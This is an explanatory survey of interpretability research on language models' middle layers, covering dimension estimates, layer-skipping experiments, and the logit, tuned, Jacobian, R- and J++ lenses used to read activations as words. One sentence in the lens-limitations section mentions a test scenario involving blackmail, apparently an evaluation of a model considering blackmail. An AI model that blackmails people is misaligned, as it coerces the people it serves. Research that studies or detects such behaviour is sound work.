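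Both formulas count straight directions, which can overstate how many numbers it takes to locate an activation. Suppose a layer places the twelve months evenly around a circle. The circle spreads equally in two directions, so its effective dimension is 2. But the angle alone is enough to identify any month, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Estimating the intrinsic dimension takes a nonlinear method.

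Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE, which estimates the dimension d of a set of points from the ratios between each point's distances to its nearer and farther neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, the number within a distance r of any point grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. A point's 20th-nearest neighbour is therefore about twice as far away as its 10th on a line, 1.41 times as far on a flat sheet, and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions.

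The team sampled 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and recorded the last token's activation in every layer. The intrinsic dimension of these activations was only in the tens. It rose to a peak, fell, and in most models rose again to a smaller peak near the end. The team placed the end of the main peak at the first inflection point after the maximum, and the start roughly where the rising curve reaches the same height. Shuffling the words kept the dimension low in every layer, and an untrained network had no peak. The peak therefore seems to depend on both the model's training and the text making sense.

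Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. That figure is based on 15 data points from only five models, so it isn't strong evidence.

In a 2026 sequel, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello compared the peak with brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. Three people had listened to about 20 hours each in an fMRI scanner, and nine had listened to a single 30-minute episode with electrodes on the brain. For each layer of six language models, the team fitted a linear map from activations to brain signals and scored its predictions on held-out recordings. The best layer for predicting brain signals was between 40% and 70% of the way through the model, whereas the last layer was always best for predicting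 the next token.

The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was usually the best layer for predicting brain activity or next to it, and never more than five layers away. Across the layers of the language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for the electrodes. In Pythia 6.9B, both intrinsic dimension and the fMRI score peaked at layer 13.

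This is fairly good evidence that the peak reflects something about language rather than a quirk of the estimator. But high dimension alone doesn't produce the match. Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with the fMRI signal, while those layers exceeded 0.1. Linear estimates of dimension gave weaker results, so someone who computes only the participation ratio may not find the same pattern.

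### A peak in one study and a dip in another

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found instead that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, although their estimator also works from distances between neighbours. Skean and colleagues likewise found that entropy dipped in the middle of Pythia, and that the dip was more pronounced in larger versions of the model.

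The disagreement probably comes more from which activations each team collected than from how they counted dimensions. Cheng and Doimo's team used the last tokens of thousands of unrelated snippets. Zhang and colleagues used successive steps in solving 50 school maths problems, with at most 30 tokens from each, and Skean and colleagues measured the spread of tokens within one prompt. If a middle layer writes the topic of a passage into every position, activations from the same passage would become more alike while activations from different passages would move apart, so measurements at that layer could dip within passages and peak across them.

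That explanation is a guess, but the choice of tokens does affect the curve. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) computed the participation ratio for sequences that all ended in a full stop. At the full stop, effective dimension rose and fell in the early layers and then settled. At the token three places earlier, which varied between sequences, the curve was broader and often had several peaks. A dimension curve can therefore identify the middle layers only for the kind of text and the token positions used to compute it.

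### How similar the layers are

Comparing layers with each other shows where the model reorganises its information. One approach takes each text's nearest neighbour in layer A and finds how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer B. Cheng and Doimo's team used a score called information imbalance:

Δ(A→B) = 2 × (average rank in B) / (number of texts).

With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 0.1, which the team treated as low. If A carried no information about B, the average rank would be about 5,000 and the score would be 1. Texts that were neighbours in the high-dimensional layers were often far apart in the first layer, which suggests that the high-dimensional layers no longer group texts by surface wording. The same texts also tended to be neighbours in these layers across different models, which is some reassurance because the models were trained separately.

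Zhang and colleagues tested abstraction more directly. They wrote short sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common, so that "cat dog dog cat" in one matches "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They then compared the activations for the two vocabularies with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when sequences with similar activations in one vocabulary have counterparts with similar activations in the other.

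CKA rose in the middle layers. A classifier trained to identify the rule in one vocabulary also worked best on the other vocabulary in these layers, and the word the model had just read became harder to identify. The classifiers used only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so information written by earlier layers contributed little to a layer's score. The team reports the same general pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that abstraction peaks in the middle, although patterns of repeated words are a rather limited kind of abstraction.

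In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used cosine similarity to compare each layer's contribution with the residual stream it is added to. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, and a negative value suggests that it erases some of it. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half tended to erase. Near the middle, this switched sharply to strengthening, and the contributions became smaller relative to the stream at about the same place. The measure is crude, since a layer that erases one thing and writes another can look as if it only erases.

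### Skipping and swapping layers

None of these comparisons shows which layers the model needs. Deleting a layer tests this more directly, and it is easy to do because a skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so the next layer receives the stream unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reported in 2023 that deleting a single layer did almost no harm unless it was the first layer.

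In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer 7, for example, ran before layer 6. Tested on a million tokens of varied text, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of their operations must work in either order.

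From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | What the model does | Evidence that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers is very harmful |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text from context | Classifiers improve quickly, but the next token is still hard to read off |
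| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

On this account, the middle is mainly the feature-engineering stage. It ends about halfway through the model, where neurons that raise particular scores begin to appear. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that a model can be in more than one stage at once, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to a particular kind of token.

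A middle layer can matter a great deal even if the model still works without it, because other parts of the model can take over its role. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, other heads supplied the name when the experimenters removed the name movers.

The effect of skipping layers also depends on the text. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping all found maths to be the exception, and that one team could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on a general-knowledge test but not on maths. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict Lad and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that, on school maths problems, skipping middle layers disturbed later layers more than skipping outer ones. They also removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B in order of a score meant to show how far each head combines information. Accuracy fell most when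 they started with the high-scoring heads, which in their models are mostly in the middle, and least when they started with the low-scoring heads. Removing heads in random order had an effect between the two.

### Which layers affect later tokens

The skipping experiment by Csordás and colleagues is the most useful one for finding long-lived representations because it separates effects on the current token from effects on later tokens. They skipped a layer at every position up to some point in the text, then measured how much the contributions of later layers changed at positions after that point. Suppose a later layer normally adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5, but adds (3, 1) when the earlier layer is skipped. The difference, (0, 3), has length 3, so the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6.

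Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top, but it did affect the model's prediction of the next token. This suggests that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, and that the information the model will reuse is ready by about halfway. The main experiments used only 10 maths problems, but the researchers recorded the largest change anywhere in those problems, so a layer with an occasional strong effect should have shown up.

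A network can store information for later tokens even though it is trained to predict the next one. In the Mary and John prompt, a duplicate-token head marks the second "John" as a repeat. This hardly helps to predict the next token, "gave", but the model uses the mark four tokens later.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the gradient, the signal that tells the training procedure how to change each parameter, into three parts that add up to the whole. Direct learning comes from an activation's effect on the prediction at its own position, such as the second "John". Pre-caching comes from its effect on later predictions, such as the one at "to", where attention heads can read it. Training lowers the total error over all positions, so it favours storing what will help later. Circuit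 sharing arises because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at "to" can also turn up at "John", whether or not anything uses it there.

They tested this on small models with a made-up task. The first half of each input was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Detecting that the previous token was "A" doesn't help a model predict the next random token, but the model needs that information later to predict the second half. When they stopped the training signal from flowing back through attention to earlier positions, the models could not learn the task.

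They also estimated how much each route contributed to the representation of board squares in a model trained on random games of Othello. For squares that had no effect on the next legal move, the 95% interval for direct learning was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. So a good part of what a model encodes beyond the next token may be a by-product of shared parameters and have no use at that position.

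The network's structure is another reason to expect reusable information to be ready before the last layers. Attention in one layer can read only what earlier layers have written, so nothing the last layer writes at "John" can reach "to", and only the last layer can read what the second-to-last layer writes there. The later a layer is, the less the model can reduce its training loss by using that layer to store information for other positions.

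### Where the prediction takes over

Haim and McNamee looked for the end of the middle by finding where the prediction takes over. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", using all 144 combinations of twelve months and twelve intervals. They changed the activations in two ways, each by adding a vector in one layer. The first moved the activation at "March" towards that of another month, such as May. The second moved the activation at the final "is" towards the average for prompts with a different answer.

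Changing the input month shifted the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the final token did so in roughly the last third. Changes at "March" may stop affecting the answer because the final position already has its own copy of the month, so the last third of the layers could still hold information about the input.

Similarity also means something different in the last third of the layers, where two activations that point in similar directions tend to lead to similar predictions. In ordinary text, this link is absent from the early layers. Changing only the direction of the final token's activation could change the answer in the late layers, but changing only its length never did. If the logits are 2 for July and 1 for August, doubling the length makes them roughly 4 and 2, so the model becomes more confident but still answers July. Two texts can therefore be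 close in a late layer because the same word comes next, while closeness in a middle layer is more likely to reflect what the texts are about.

### When the measures conflict

The main results so far give the following ranges. Percentages are shares of the model's depth.

| Measure | Models | Where the middle falls |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for other tasks | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba | Best layer often near 50% |
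| Peak in intrinsic dimension | Llama 3 8B and three similar models | About 20% to 60% |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension | OPT 6.7B | About 53% to 72% |
| Prediction of brain recordings | Six OPT and Pythia models | Best layer at 40% to 70% |
| Deleting or swapping one layer | GPT-2, Pythia | Nearly everything except the ends |
| Effect on later tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Ends near 50% |
| Changing an input token | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Ends near 67% |

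Some of the spread comes from differences between the models. OPT's peak comes much later than Llama's even though the two have the same number of layers and the same width, so the cause may be training data or other details of the architecture. Languages may also matter. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study in which a multilingual model's representations of different languages grew more alike until about three-quarters of the way through its layers.

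A larger model seems to have mostly the same layout as a smaller one, spread over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger has 48, so layer 14 of the smaller model should correspond roughly to layer 24 of the larger. Matching layers by relative depth is a sensible first guess for a new model from a familiar family, though it may be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the heads that combine information were concentrated in an early-to-middle region in Qwen3-4B but spread over a broader range of layers in the 14B model.

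The effect of the task is less clear. Csordás and colleagues found that harder maths problems and questions with more steps did not make Llama use later layers, but small models that they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and newer ones are much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so the experiment needs repeating. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) found that when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, there were more layers between the one where the right answer first appeared and the one where it became final.

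One conflict is about where the middle ends in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Csordás and colleagues replaced the activation of one prompt token at a time with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic question, this mattered until about layer 16 and had little effect afterwards. Haim and McNamee could still change the answer to a calendar question by altering an input token until about layer 21. The dimension peak in the closely related Llama 3 8B starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. Layers 7 to 16 of this model are therefore in the middle by all three measures, but the measures give different results for layers 17 to 21.

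When measures disagree about which layers count as the middle, researchers should choose the measure that fits the purpose of their study. If they are studying a representation that the model uses over many tokens, they should decide where the middle ends by a layer's effect on later tokens, because the other measures don't test for reuse. A layer's activations can span many dimensions or predict brain recordings without affecting later tokens. The middle can reasonably start where texts stop clustering by surface wording. Researchers should measure both boundaries on the same kind of prompts as the main study, since task and token position can move them. If a finding holds only in disputed layers, they should report that, and they can check a few layers on either side with little extra work.

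Researchers should also choose the layers using different prompts from those they use to test the finding. If all 32 layers were equally good and each layer's score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best layer would still score about 4 points above the average by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could still account for a gain of 2 points.

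## Reading middle layers as words

Once researchers have chosen a range of middle layers, the easiest way to find out what those layers represent is to translate their activations into words. A lens uses a fixed map to turn an activation into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the researcher reads the tokens with the highest scores. The unembedding matrix gives these scores after the last layer, but a lens for a middle layer should also account for what the remaining layers would do to the activation.

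### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, ignores the remaining layers. It multiplies the activation h by the unembedding W, as if the model stopped there:

scores = W h

This works fairly well in late layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction in a late layer usually keeps its meaning until the last layer. The method works badly in early layers, where the model may encode a word along a direction mostly unrelated to that word's row in W.

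The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A and a list of constants b:

scores = W (A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

In July 2026 an Anthropic team proposed a correction that doesn't involve training a predictor. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

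scores = W J h

Here J is a matrix of the average effects of small changes at the middle layer on the final layer. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the final layer changes per unit change in the j-th number in the middle layer. The team computed these effects by backpropagation on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them over the texts, the positions where the change occurs, and the positions where it has an effect, which are the current position and all later ones.

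Take a vocabulary of two tokens and an activation h = (1, 2). Let W be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let the rows of J be (0, 2) and (1, 0). The logit lens gives

W h = (1, 2),

so it favours the second token. The Jacobian lens gives

J h = (0×1 + 2×2, 1×1 + 0×2) = (4, 1),

so it favours the first. In this example, the later layers double the second entry and move it into first place, and the logit lens takes no account of that. (Real lenses also apply the model's final rescaling step before the unembedding.)

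### How the three lenses differ in practice

Most of the Anthropic results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. One test prompt asks indirectly for the colour of Mars. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows the right answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards, but not the step that led to it.

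The tuned lens skips the step because it is trained to predict the model's output. If later layers work out "eight" whenever a middle layer represents "spider", the lens learns to translate the spider direction as "eight". The Jacobian instead measures what happens when "spider" becomes very slightly stronger on an arbitrary text. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic invited, argues that such a small change doesn't set off the later computation, so the Jacobian lens shows what is in the activation now.

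In the first third of the model, the tuned lens barely uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that A was effectively the identity there and that the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b alone. In the two-token example, b = (3, 0) would give (4, 2) for the activation (1, 2) and (3, 2) for the activation (0, 2). The first token scores higher both times because of b, which is the same for every input.

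The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, which matters when a model stores information before using it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions.

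To compare the lenses, the team wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens found these words most often in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and larger for rhymes, misspellings and arithmetic. But the J-lens was the worst at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best.

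The test compares lenses fairly, but it is weak evidence of how useful any of them is to someone who doesn't know the answer. It counts a word as found if the word ranks near the top in any layer, and an investigator would have to pick that word out from hundreds of others.

### The J-space

Each row of the matrix WJ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combinations of unlimited J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. This set is not a linear subspace.

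Suppose there are two dimensions and three tokens, with J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one vector is allowed at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The closest point on any ray to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). The J-space part has 9/10 of the activation's squared length.

In Sonnet 4.5 the J-space part was much smaller. It accounted for less than 10% of activation variance in every layer, after the team subtracted what the same number of random directions would explain. At a typical position, about 25 J-lens vectors were active above chance levels.

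A word in a J-lens readout may stand in for a broader topic, so it is a mistake to read the top 25 words as 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens's top 25 at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale" and "submarine".

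The J-space has meaningful contents only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Below that range the readouts are mostly noise, and above it they switch to the next token. Within this range, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readout across neighbouring positions, as expected if the model uses the information for more than one token.

All of these boundaries come from the J-lens, so the team also looked for a change at layer 38 without using it. They gave the model sentences in which one word's embedding was a mixture of the embeddings for two country names. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. Something does seem to change around layer 38, but the exact starting layer is uncertain because the switch sharpened gradually between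 about layers 21 and 42.

The range ends much later than most of the previous section's estimates of the middle. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later positions. The two findings may be compatible, because the attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors between positions are concentrated in the first half of the range. The later layers could therefore hold readable words that matter mainly for the current prediction.

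### Testing report

In the simplest test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" at the colon just before the model answered "Soccer". The team then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would end up with 1 of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

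This result is nearly guaranteed, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect which words the model produces. A harder question is whether the J-space matters more for what the model reports than other representations of the same concept. To test this, the team obtained a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They asked the model to describe the concept, took the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, even though both changes were the same size.

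Part of this striking contrast follows from how J-lens vectors are defined. Each one is the direction that raises its token's average score fastest, so whatever remains after removing the relevant vectors will tend to do little to make the model say the word.

Another experiment is more informative about representations that last over many tokens. The team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. They added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" only to the activations on the user's message. In most trials the model named the concept, but only when it reached the point in its reply where it described the thought. The vector therefore made "lightning" available without forcing the model to say it.

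Attention heads have to carry this information forward. When the team switched off the 1% of heads that best copied J-lens vectors, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers caused no drop. The damage was quite specific, since the model's top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

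### Testing deliberate control

To test control, the team asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange". When the team asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

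The target almost never appeared in the readout unless the prompt mentioned it. It appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to focus on it. But a mere mention made the target appear nearly as often as an instruction to focus did, and telling the model not to think about it had about the same effect as a mention. Much of what looks like control is therefore probably priming. The best evidence for control is that the target appeared less often after an instruction to ignore it than after a mere mention.

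In another comparison, the team gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens, and in four such tests the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations. The team also built a probe for each property from examples that really had it, then removed the J-space part from the probe. The instruction moved the probe's reading by at most about one standard deviation, whereas real examples moved it by three to six. The model apparently adds "python" to the J-space without changing how it represents the code elsewhere.

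### Testing silent reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the model gave the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

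Swapping the animals might work only because the spider vector contains some "8" and the ant vector some "6". The team tested this by swapping the answers directly, which worked only in later layers, about 17% of the model's depth after the point where swapping the animals worked. Nanda considers this good evidence against the simpler explanation, but he found some prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, where the two swaps worked about equally well.

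The team repeated the earlier split on 90 two-step questions, again using vectors obtained without the J-lens:

| What the team swapped | New item in top five outputs (report) | New answer ranked first (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

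The reasoning column is better evidence than the report column because the model's final word is not the word the team swapped. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector acts mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. But 28% is not negligible, and the J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance of these vectors.

Some intermediate words guide more than one later token. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the J-lens at the start of that line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". Because "coming" also changed to "morning", the model had been choosing words to fit a planned ending. In a sum with several steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared near the top of the lens ranking first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

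If many parts of the model can use the same vector, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but none of the 48 swaps between numbers worked at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of "four" doesn't match the J-lens vector for that token.

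### What the model can do without it

The J-space seems to matter for some uses of information and not for others. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was in the readout during all of these tasks, so a word can appear in a lens's readout without affecting what the model is doing.

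The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding the odd one out. Accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero under the heaviest version of this intervention. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the intermediate results it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

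Anthropic's summary for general readers says that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong, because the model could still do maths on paper and answer multiple-choice questions. The team also concedes that it can't predict which tasks need the J-space, so calling the unaffected tasks "automatic" labels the results more than it explains them.

### Function and experience

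The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. They found that MLPs in the middle of the range amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, which suggests that many parts of the network are set up to use them. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture. A single pass through a language model has no feedback loops, which are central to the theory, and they did not show that the rest of the processing consists of separate specialised modules.

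Having such a function is different from having experiences. Philosophers call information access-conscious when a system can use it for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The tests above concern only access, and the paper takes no position on how access relates to experience. Readers can easily miss this distinction because the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times, by Axios' count in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

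In one experiment, the team removed the strongest J-lens vectors while the model narrated its stream of consciousness, and the model's writing became more detached and mechanical. The same happened when the model described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about anyone's inner life, including invented people's, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model has an inner life of its own.

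Anthropic also invited comments from two of the theory's developers. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed but not fully independent. Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis made some useful predictions but warns against reading too much into an analysis made after the results were known. He also says the paper did little to change his view on whether models are conscious.

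### Cleaning up the early layers

J-lens readouts in the first third of the model are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens fails there. Failure is plausible because backpropagation from the last layer to an early one passes through many non-linear steps, each of which can add an error.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) reduces these errors by changing how the Jacobian passes through certain operations, such as normalisation, which divides an activation by a measure of its size. For an activation that is a single positive number x, the result is always x/x = 1, so the ordinary gradient is 0 and attributes none of the output to x. The R-lens treats the denominator as a constant. With x = 2, the slope is then 1/2, and multiplying it by x recovers the output of 1.

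Multiplication causes a different error. Many MLPs multiply two quantities, such as 3 and 4, to get 12. The gradient for each is the value of the other, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total. The R-lens halves both gradients, which brings the total back to 12. It also treats part of the MLP's non-linear function as a constant factor, and it leaves attention unchanged. The extra computation is negligible.

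The R-lens shows relevant words at much earlier layers than the J-lens. At "Jordan" in the basketball prompt, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens (these are layer numbers, not percentages). At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The smallest models showed no gain, but gains generally grew with model size and were largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

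On a set of 30 questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction in nearly all the models. This is decent evidence that the noise in early layers comes at least partly from the J-lens, but it doesn't show that the workspace starts at layer 2. "Italy" may be present at "Verona" because the model retrieves facts about a city as soon as it processes the name, and nobody has shown that these early words have the other properties of the J-space.

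The J++ lens deals with a different source of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that the J-lens gives every text position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy gradients. If three equally large groups of positions give effects of 2, 2.2 and −9 for the same entry of J, the plain average is −1.6, which has the wrong sign for two of the groups. Without the third group, the average is 2.1.

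The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate words more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary. The learned weights and the filter also bring back some of the choices that the original J-lens avoided, so the J++ lens is worth testing on kinds of prompts that weren't used to design it.

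### What a list of words leaves out

None of these corrections adds words to the vocabulary. In a test scenario involving blackmail, the J-lens could show only the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". An investigator who didn't already suspect blackmail could easily miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that would naturally continue with that word. The team averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and adjusted for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. With the resulting vectors, they could identify "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. On 126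 two-step questions, the J-lens performed much worse as the length of the hidden word increased from one token to four, but the template lens did not.

But the template lens is trained on contexts where the word comes next, so it sometimes produces the model's final answer early, as the tuned lens does. Researchers also have to choose its vocabulary in advance. Language models trained to describe activations in sentences don't need a preset vocabulary, but they take more compute and their descriptions are more likely to include made-up details.

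Averaging can also make a lens miss directions whose effects vary with context. If strengthening a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in texts about money and lowers it by 2 in texts about rivers, the average effect is 0 and the lens shows nothing, even though the direction matters in both. A lens built from averages favours representations that have much the same effect everywhere, so it is well suited to finding a shared format but can't show how much the model relies on representations specific to one context.

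A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong together, or the eight might refer to something else in the text. "Dog", "bites" and "man" could mean that the dog bites the man or that the man bites the dog. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model gives the contents of the J-space some structure that the lens can't show. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines whether the J-space encodes who did what to whom.

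### Open models and the charge that none of this is surprising

Outside researchers can test these claims on open models because making a J-lens takes little text. A lens made from ten texts is nearly as good as one made from 1,000. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two junior researchers working with Nanda, made a lens from 25 texts and reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, for example after a line that might have been the start of a poem, and shortly before words such as "song" or "poem". Steering the model away from them made it worse at working out the context. This new result is preliminary, but it suggests that some middle-layer representations concern what the model is about to do with a text rather than what the text is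 about. No single token in an English vocabulary would have revealed these representations.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. Refitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped, and it still ranked the answer 11,184th in the first layer. This is partly expected, because the J-lens is worse at predicting the next token on Claude too. But it also did worse on a test that was supposed to favour it. The R-lens didn't help with the smallest models either, so the J-space may be weak or absent below a certain size. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

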